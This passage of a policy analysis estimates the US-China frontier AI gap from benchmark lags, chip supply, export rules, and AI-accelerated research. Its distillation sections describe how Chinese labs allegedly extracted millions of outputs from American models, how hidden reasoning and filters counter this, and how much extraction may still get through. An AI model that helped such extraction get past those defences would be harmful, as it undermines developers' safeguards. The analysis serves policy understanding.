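State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* made a prediction that is much easier to judge, that a Chinese company would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's. It was due to be graded in October 2026. The result had to cover broad capability and survive routine updates, so K3's first place in front-end coding did not count. On 8 October, Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* showed Anthropic leading the Artificial Analysis index and Google leading Arena, so the prediction failed by its stated criteria.

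Axios' July headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*, also held up poorly, although the article mentioned that forthcoming American models might restore some of that lead. scaling01 was more definite, arguing that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released their next models. K3's fall in the rankings after the new American releases supports that argument.

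Two other predictions can't be checked yet. In June 2026, Elon Musk expected China to match that month's frontier by early 2027, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". The leading public model in June was Fable 5, which scores 160 on Epoch's index. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models should reach 160 in about February 2027, close to Musk's guess. Hindustan Times reported that earlier in 2026 Chinese developers were pessimistic about outclassing American models before 2030. They and Musk could both be right, since China could reach the American level of June 2026 within months and still not lead by 2030.

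### Converting months into ability

A gap that stays at seven months can become a larger gap in ability if the leader speeds up. This is easiest to see with time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert. METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

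Time horizons have grown exponentially. If they double every *T* months, a lag of *m* months means the leader can handle tasks 2^(*m*/*T*) times as long as the follower can. With a doubling time of seven months, a seven-month lag is a factor of two. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the factor is about 2.2 for a four-month lag, 3.85 for a seven-month lag, and 6.9 for a ten-month lag.

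The best public models in that November report had time horizons of up to 27 hours. A model seven months behind would manage tasks of about seven hours, or 13.5 hours if the doubling time were seven months. Even with a constant doubling time, the difference in hours keeps growing. When the leader reaches 54 hours, the follower reaches 14, so the difference has grown from 20 hours to 40.

These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of the doubling time depend on the tasks used. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That change raises the multiple for a seven-month lag from about 2.4 to 3.1.

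The conversion also assumes that a lag measured on general benchmarks holds for long software tasks. Chinese models tend to trail further on long tasks, so 3.85 may be too low for those, though it may be too high for everyday work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner and better specified than most real jobs, and that its human experts had little background knowledge of each project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. In OpenAI's measurements of its own work, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Even if the factor is right, being able to complete tasks 3.85 times as long does not make a model 3.85 times as useful.

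Extrapolating a single exponential trend over a year can work well. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later its author, by then working at METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had since moved to harder tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Forecasting a gap is harder because it involves two trends, and an error in either one changes the answer.

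### When to abandon a trend

A trend line becomes unreliable when the conditions that produced it change, and new training methods are the clearest example of such a change. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, a forecaster who projected the older models' pace on Epoch AI's index forward two years would have expected 12 points of progress and seen about 28. The 16-point error is more than a year of progress at the new rate.

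A second break may already have happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole American frontier doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, a seven-month lag would amount to about 16 points instead of 8.

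Statistical tests are slow to confirm a break like this. Epoch AI looked for acceleration after reasoning models arrived and found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. A fourth measure did not speed up in the same way, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. Forecasters who know that something important has changed should therefore stop relying on the old line before the scores confirm it.

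Access to chips is one such change. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies had allegedly forced Z.ai to postpone releases. Models take months to train, so the next few Chinese releases may still reflect the chips their developers had before the rules changed, and the old trend could continue for a while after the access that produced it has ended.

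Release policy can break a trend without any change in what developers can build. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a one-off jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including its internal models. If American companies keep more of their best models private, the public gap will shrink even while the real one grows. On the Chinese side, Alibaba released its larger Qwen 4 model only as a paid service. If other Chinese companies do the same, the lag of open-weight models will become a poor measure of China's overall lag.

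One or two models released after any of these changes are too few to fit a new trend line. Until there are more, it is better to start from the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has observed since 2023 and shift it up or down according to what has changed.

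## How much of the gap comes from chips, and how much do Chinese labs recover by imitation?

Given how few chips Chinese developers have, their models should be further behind American ones than they are. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the American advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover half of that lead by training their models on the outputs of American ones. That leaves six or seven months, close to the gap analysts measure. Both factors are now changing. In the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers made their models harder to copy.

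### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and ignore differences in memory and software. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up the chips China has bought, smuggled, made and rented, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, started from the work the chips do, such as running chatbots and training models, and got the same total without having seen Zakaria's.

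The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's total depends heavily on the share of China's chips he assumes are in use. The work he identified needed only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and he reached 2.8 million by assuming that a fifth of the chips are running at any moment. His range for that share, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips but struggles to get enough of them made. It obtained about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company, in breach of export controls. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, equates these with about a million H100s. Huawei's newest chips come from the Chinese foundry SMIC instead. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared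 with 90% at TSMC. Fast memory is the other bottleneck. The United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that publishes on AI risk.

Forecasts of Huawei's chip output use different methods but agree that it will remain far behind American output. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites IFP's forecast that in 2026 Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and the United States 6.89 million, which puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of America's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would fall from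 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

China has some ways to compensate. Heffernan reports that Huawei links more chips into each system and supplies them with far more electricity, that a Chinese company has begun small-scale production of an advanced type of memory, and that Beijing has ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. The order guarantees customers for Huawei but doesn't reduce SMIC's failure rate.

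Licensed American chips have mattered less than many people expected. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than its current Blackwell chips. IFP had estimated that Blackwell systems are only 1.5 times as good for training, so Chinese labs with H200s could match American training systems at about 50% extra cost. But the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s, to protect the domestic chip industry. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards fall just under the export limits.

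Smuggling probably supplied much more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Trade records support a large figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of these chips may have reached leading labs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* mentions reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to sell there. Enforcement can reduce smuggling, though. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

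Renting is China's biggest source of American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent rents from Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. 80,000 Hours expects American chips from all sources to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

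### The rental rule of November 2026

Renting grew because the law was unclear. A 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered a data centre that only rented out computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, now says the ban always covered this. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

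Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. This is low compared with the compute that China dedicates to training, which Corvino estimates at 128,000 H100-equivalents, more than 170 times as much.

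The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for customers with American headquarters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

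Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The full effect on Chinese training should therefore come after that date, though Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region already has spare capacity because Chinese customers have lost access.

### What the ratios compare

Estimates of the American compute advantage range from about 5:1 to more than 30:1, mostly because analysts count different things.

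IFP's figure of 16 to 1 compares the leading American labs with the leading Chinese ones, and includes the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's article on how China would respond to an American slowdown. 80,000 Hours mistakenly presents it as a national figure. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also compared labs when he said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). IFP's estimate is near the bottom of his range.

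National ratios are mostly lower. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI capacity at 74% and China's at 14%, or about 5 to 1. New supply is more lopsided. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States received about 72% of the computing power added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. If China's share was 8%, the ratio would be 9 to 1. In the first half of 2026, the US share of new supply was 78%.

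| Ratio | Who is compared | What is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Leading labs | Compute they can use, including rentals |
| 10 to 1 | Whole countries | Alexander's estimate of the total in late 2025, and IFP's forecast of new supply in 2026 with the usual smuggling |
| 9 to 1 | Whole countries | New supply from 2022 to mid-2026, if China's share was 8% |
| 5 to 1 | Whole countries | High-end capacity in 2025 |

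The highest ratio, 31 to 1, is IFP's forecast for 2026 assuming no smuggling. New supply indicates how the total stock of chips will change, so the older national ratios will probably prove too low if the controls hold.

The comparison between labs is the most relevant one for forecasting frontier models, because chips used for other purposes, such as surveillance cameras, don't help labs like DeepSeek. But it may overstate the gap in training compute. Labs divide their chips between training new models and serving customers, and a Chinese lab with few customers could devote a larger share of its chips to training. Heim compares chips to production lines, and argues that a company with fewer lines can still make one flagship product but will struggle to make it in quantity. On this view, the ratio for a single training run could be well below 16 to 1. However, Heim also expected Chinese models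 to match American ones during 2025, which did not happen on Epoch AI's index.

Export controls are only one reason for the ratio. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese labs are short of compute partly because they lack capital. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They therefore could not match American spending on chips even if the US lifted every export control.

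### From a ratio to a lead in months

Effective compute is the amount of computing power that developers use multiplied by how efficiently they use it. It grows when they get more chips and when they find better training methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, and that the follower has equally good methods but only 1/*R* of the compute. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader's effective compute was 1/*R* of today's. In months, the lead is

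12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

ChinaTalk reports IFP's result that a ratio of 16 produces a lead of 13 months. Solving for *g* gives ln *g* = 12 × 2.77 / 13 = 2.56, so *g* is about 13. Developers would reach that rate if, for example, they used four times as much computing power each year and got 3.25 times as much out of each unit. With the same *g*, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months to the lead, and a ratio of 9 gives a lead of about 10 months.

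The answer is sensitive to *g*, which nobody can measure directly:

| Ratio | Lead if *g* = 5 | Lead if *g* = 13 | Lead if *g* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 12.0 months | 7.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 9 to 1 | 16.4 months | 10.3 months | 8.2 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17.2 months | 10.8 months | 8.6 months |
| 16 to 1 | 20.7 months | 13.0 months | 10.3 months |

Alexander's rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years implies a *g* between about 3 and 10. By that rule, a 16-to-1 advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, so IFP's conversion is more conservative.

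These numbers determine how much catching up imitation has to explain. Chinese models trail by about seven months. If chips alone should put them 13 months behind, they are recovering six months somehow. If the right ratio is 5 to 1, chips account for the whole gap, leaving almost nothing for imitation to explain. With a ratio of 16 and a *g* of 5, they are recovering nearly 14 months. IFP's account of imitation therefore depends on both its ratio and its growth rate, and without either one it would need separate evidence.

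The formula also assumes that the two sides' methods are equally good. If methods improve 3.25-fold a year and Chinese methods were a year behind, the effective ratio would be 52 rather than 16, and the lead would be 18.5 months rather than 13. The 13-month figure therefore already includes the effect of Chinese labs either learning American methods quickly or inventing equally good ones.

### How distillation works

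Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, with or without the consent of the teacher's owner. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses "adversarial" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or the companies under its jurisdiction.

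CNAS describes four uses for a teacher model. It can write new training examples, produce step-by-step reasoning for the student model to imitate, remove errors and duplicates from existing data, and grade the student's attempts at hard problems. Grading is valuable because some answers are hard to check. For example, judging whether a student has correctly translated a whole program into another language requires a very capable model.

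Imitation saves computing power because a student model that starts from worked solutions can skip much of the trial and error in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

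Copying does not remove the need for chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much compute the copier has for training. A company with few chips therefore can't reach the frontier by copying alone. Copying also helps less as the student approaches its teacher, so a follower that gets half its speed from copying the leader should slow down as it gets close. This is a reason to distrust trend lines that show China overtaking the United States.

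ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he banned the company's AI division from distilling any outside model. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it. The Information reported that his motive was to avoid angering the White House.

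### How much does imitation recover?

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At IFP's growth rate, 13 months of progress is equivalent to a sixteenfold increase in compute, so 6.5 months is equivalent to a fourfold increase. 80,000 Hours uses the same comparison. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which suggests that distillation recovers a similar proportion of the gap but fewer months.

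ChinaTalk regards IFP's work as the best so far but describes the evidence used to calibrate it as scarce, and mentions DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a big improvement, but DeepSeek owned the stronger model and had full access to its reasoning. The small model was far below the frontier, and weaker models have more to gain from learning from a stronger one. Mathematics also suits distillation, because a computer can check the answers. Estimating months of progress at the frontier from one test score takes a lot of judgement.

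A better experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the starting model and both sets of data, and that each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would concentrating on commercially useful skills.

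ChinaTalk thinks the true benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of drafting. Drafting covers everything a follower gains from trailing a leader, as a cyclist does in another's slipstream. Data companies sell American labs the newest training tasks at a premium, and often sell them more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. Knowledge also spreads through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and spies who steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. A follower also learns what is worth building. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

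tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and they put smuggled chips in the second. This is a useful way to think about China's dependence, but it should not be added to IFP's figures. The 16-to-1 ratio already counts rented chips, and should count any smuggled ones that the labs use, so treating them as part of drafting too would count them twice.

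ChinaTalk's numbers don't quite fit together. It adds about two months to the measured lead to account for American models that companies have not released, which makes the real gap about nine months. If distillation recovers 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without it, but chips can explain only 13 of those months. American labs may have an advantage besides chips, such as better methods or more talented staff. If they don't, distillation recovers closer to four months. A range of three to eight months seems fair for all forms of imitation combined, with IFP's 6.5 in the upper half.

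### What companies and governments have disclosed

Chinese developers have collected outputs from American models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples used to train R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have 8 to 21 times that many, which is a lot, but less than the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS describes.

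Anthropic's September report was much bigger, accusing five companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. This weakens the argument in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* that the big Chinese technology companies have less need to copy because they have more data of their own. The article had also noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them.

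The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. Chris McGuire reports in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the White House also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American labs. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies whose copying amounts to theft.

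Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese officials instead told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in the same article, found that distillation from American models has become mainstream in Chinese industry. Most of it goes into small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing, so the review provides little evidence about the frontier.

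Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and its counts measure how much companies collected, not how much they gained. CNAS replies that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not make such an effort if it did not help them. That is persuasive evidence of some benefit, but it is consistent with a gain of either one month or six.

### Do the new defences work?

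Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Even a 90% cut might leave a lot of data. The five companies in Anthropic's September report were collecting about 36 million messages a month. At a tenth of that rate, or 3.6 million a month, it would take less than five months to match the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure. If the first few million examples are the most useful, as seems likely, losing 90% of the data would remove much less than 90% of the benefit. With a 99% cut, matching the February total would take almost four years.

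Anthropic expects distillers to adapt to the defences, which also protect some skills better than others. Hiding a model's reasoning works well for mathematics, because the distiller may then see only a single number. It does less for coding, because the customer has to receive the code. Agentic coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China has relied most on imitation, is also one of the skills that matter most for automating AI research.

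### The case for Chinese efficiency

The main rival explanation is that Chinese labs get more out of each chip. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that distillation explains less than many people in Washington would like to believe. It attributes R1's efficiency mostly to a change in reinforcement learning, and counts Moonshot's work on large groups of cooperating agents as homegrown. AI Under Heaven emphasizes imitation, but it also describes Chinese labs as world leaders in research on model efficiency.

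By the formula, Chinese labs would need to get four times as much as American labs from the same compute to make up 6.5 months without drafting. Getting twice as much would make up half of that, or 3.25 months.

ChinaTalk finds even this unlikely. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover better methods faster, since discovering them takes experiments that need chips. A chip shortage gives Chinese researchers a strong motive to use chips efficiently, but Chinese labs publish many of their best ideas, so American labs can adopt them and the advantage from those ideas will not last long. Efficiency could plausibly account for a month or two of the recovery, but a lasting fourfold advantage would be extraordinary.

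### What the gap should do in 2027

The new defences and the rental rule provide a test. If distillation recovers 6.5 months and the defences hold, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13. This would take time, because even if Chinese progress stopped, the backward-looking gap would widen by only one month per month. If Chinese labs advanced at half the American pace, the gap would reach ten months around June 2027 and 13 around the end of that year. Data they have already collected will delay this, and CNAS notes that Chinese labs can also distil from one another.

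If efficiency is the better explanation, the defences should make little difference and the gap should stay near seven months. But losing chips to the rental rule would set Chinese labs back whichever explanation is right. A lab that lost half its compute would fall about three months further behind. A gap of ten months in late 2027 could therefore mean that distillation was half as valuable as IFP thinks, or that it was worthless and the rental rule worked.

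Anthropic makes a bolder forecast, that closing the loopholes in restrictions on both chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With a *g* of 13, a 24-month lead would require a compute ratio of about 170 to 1. If China had only Huawei's chips, IFP's production forecast for 2026 would imply a ratio between 43 and 111 to 1, and a lead of 18 to 22 months once older chips no longer mattered. Most of Anthropic's range is therefore arithmetically possible, but the top would require nearly perfect enforcement and some further American advantage.

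Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the causes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the rental rule should hurt it less than it hurts Z.ai, which has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. ByteDance should lose little from the new defences if its staff have obeyed Zhang's ban. If ByteDance keeps pace with the American frontier while the companies that Anthropic accused fall behind, particularly in coding, the drafting account will look much stronger. If they all keep pace while still collecting little data, IFP's estimate of 6.5 months was too high.

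## What happens to the lead when AI does much of the research?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, which may speed up research again. If this feedback loop is strong enough, a country with a lead of only a few months could pull far ahead of its rival.

People still direct the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. In *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15–20%. Engineering is just part of the work, and experiments also need chips. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress and extra compute and data for the rest, so even doubling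 the pace of algorithmic progress would make overall AI progress only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

### How a six-month lead grows or shrinks

In a simple example of how the loop could affect a lead, the leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0, where each unit of capability is one month of progress at the old, human-led pace. A developer's research runs at the old speed until it reaches 6, then at twice that speed from 6 to 18, four times that speed from 18 to 42, and eight times that speed from 42 to 90. The leader takes six months to complete each of the three faster stages, and the follower completes each one six months after the leader.

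The table compares this case with two others. If returns diminish, research doubles in speed between 6 and 18 but then drops to half the old pace, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If results leak, research keeps speeding up, but the follower soon has everything the leader had two months earlier.

| Months since the start | Gap if research keeps speeding up | Gap if returns diminish | Gap if results leak |
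|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| 18 | 48 | 3 | 16 |

When research keeps speeding up, the capability gap grows eightfold in a year and a half, though the follower stays exactly six months behind. Diminishing returns shrink the gap because the leader runs into the hard problems first. Leaks cut the gap to a third of what it would otherwise be, but it still grows.

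The lag in months grows only if the follower gets less help from AI than the leader did at the same stage. If a chip shortage limits the follower to half the extra speed, its research runs 1.5 times as fast where the leader's ran twice as fast, and 2.5 times as fast where the leader's ran four times as fast. The follower then reaches level 18 eight months after the leader, and level 42 almost 12 months after.

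Leaks are hard to stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that a government could lock researchers in a military base and take away their phones, but many would quit, which would slow the leader down. The speed-up itself can also leak. Chinese labs use American models as tools for their own AI research, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. A Chinese engineer who writes code with Claude gets some of the same help as an American one.

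### Compute as a workforce

While people do the research, extra chips allow more experiments but don't add researchers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) explains that as AI systems take over the work, the same chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so a country with more compute also has a larger research staff.

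Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this could make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese lab's if their models were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research is hard to divide up, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

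His conversion is close to a square root, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. The same rule applied to IFP's 16-to-1 ratio between leading labs would imply that American research is four times as fast as Chinese research. The choice of ratio therefore matters as much here as in estimates of the present gap.

The AI Futures Project has modelled a more extreme case, in which AI increases the number of top-quality researchers a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. Research runs only 25 times as fast, because the researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, 3.5 times as many researchers would make research 1.8 times as fast, even without extra chips for experiments. Parrack's figure of 1.9, which includes extra chips, looks conservative by comparison.

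The group uses its result to dismiss the idea that China could win through talent, saying that having two to four times as many researchers would barely matter. That is reasonable once AI workers vastly outnumber people, but less convincing for the next year or two, because by the same relationship that advantage would speed up research by 1.4 to 1.9 times.

If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as China's and nothing leaked, China would need a year to match just over six months of American progress, and the lead would grow by almost six months a year. The lead has not grown at anything like this rate since 2023, despite a large American advantage in compute. But people did most of the research for most of that time, and Chinese labs made up some of the difference by copying, so the record is only weak evidence against Parrack's mechanism.

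Compute also limits what a follower gains from theft. A stolen model gives China the leader's capability but not the leader's chips, so China can run fewer copies of it. Similarly, Epoch AI observes that a new training method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. A theft could erase the lead in a day, but the lead would then start to grow again.

Outside research, the effect of compute is more direct. Parrack expects the United States to be able to run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and American labs matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 17, times as much left for everything else. He concludes that the United States has room to slow its research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise predicts that the chip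 shortage will hurt China mainly by limiting how widely it can use AI and how many approaches its companies can try, because training frontier models takes only a fraction of a country's compute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that the loop has started is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 people at the company. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

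The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models behind the estimate, all of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 that excluded its newest internal model.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually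 slow. Employees' estimates were far higher, with informal polls suggesting that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered these very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The redactions also protect commercial secrets. But if McCandlish is right that a written description would help competitors, some of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a spy or a departing employee could pass on.

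METR studied one American company, so its report contains no measurement of how fast Chinese labs are improving. Combining it with estimates of the gap gives a rough idea. Suppose China was seven months behind in October 2025, and that the whole American frontier then doubled its pace, as Anthropic apparently did. The lag a year later would depend on how much China had sped up:

| China's pace, compared with before October 2025 | Lag after one year |
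|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.5 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 7 months |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 months |

In the first row, China spends seven months reaching the American level of October 2025. It then spends five more months at the old pace making progress that took the Americans two and a half months, so it ends up 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 months behind. If both sides double their pace, the lag halves, because the Americans now need half as long to make the same progress.

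China's public models are still about seven months behind, so Chinese labs have probably sped up too, though by less than Anthropic. Some of this speedup could come from their own use of AI, and some from copying American models that were themselves improving faster. The evidence is too imprecise to conclude more. The gap between the two countries' internal models is probably eight or nine months, which would be consistent with Chinese labs having hardly sped up, and Anthropic may not be typical of American companies.

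A growing lead might also take months to become visible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and thought the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

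### AI 2027

Published scenarios try to describe how such a loop would affect the rivalry. A scenario is a dated story about the future. Unlike a trend line through past benchmark scores, it can show how one event causes another. For example, a theft can shrink the lead, and the smaller lead can then make the leader less willing to pause for safety work.

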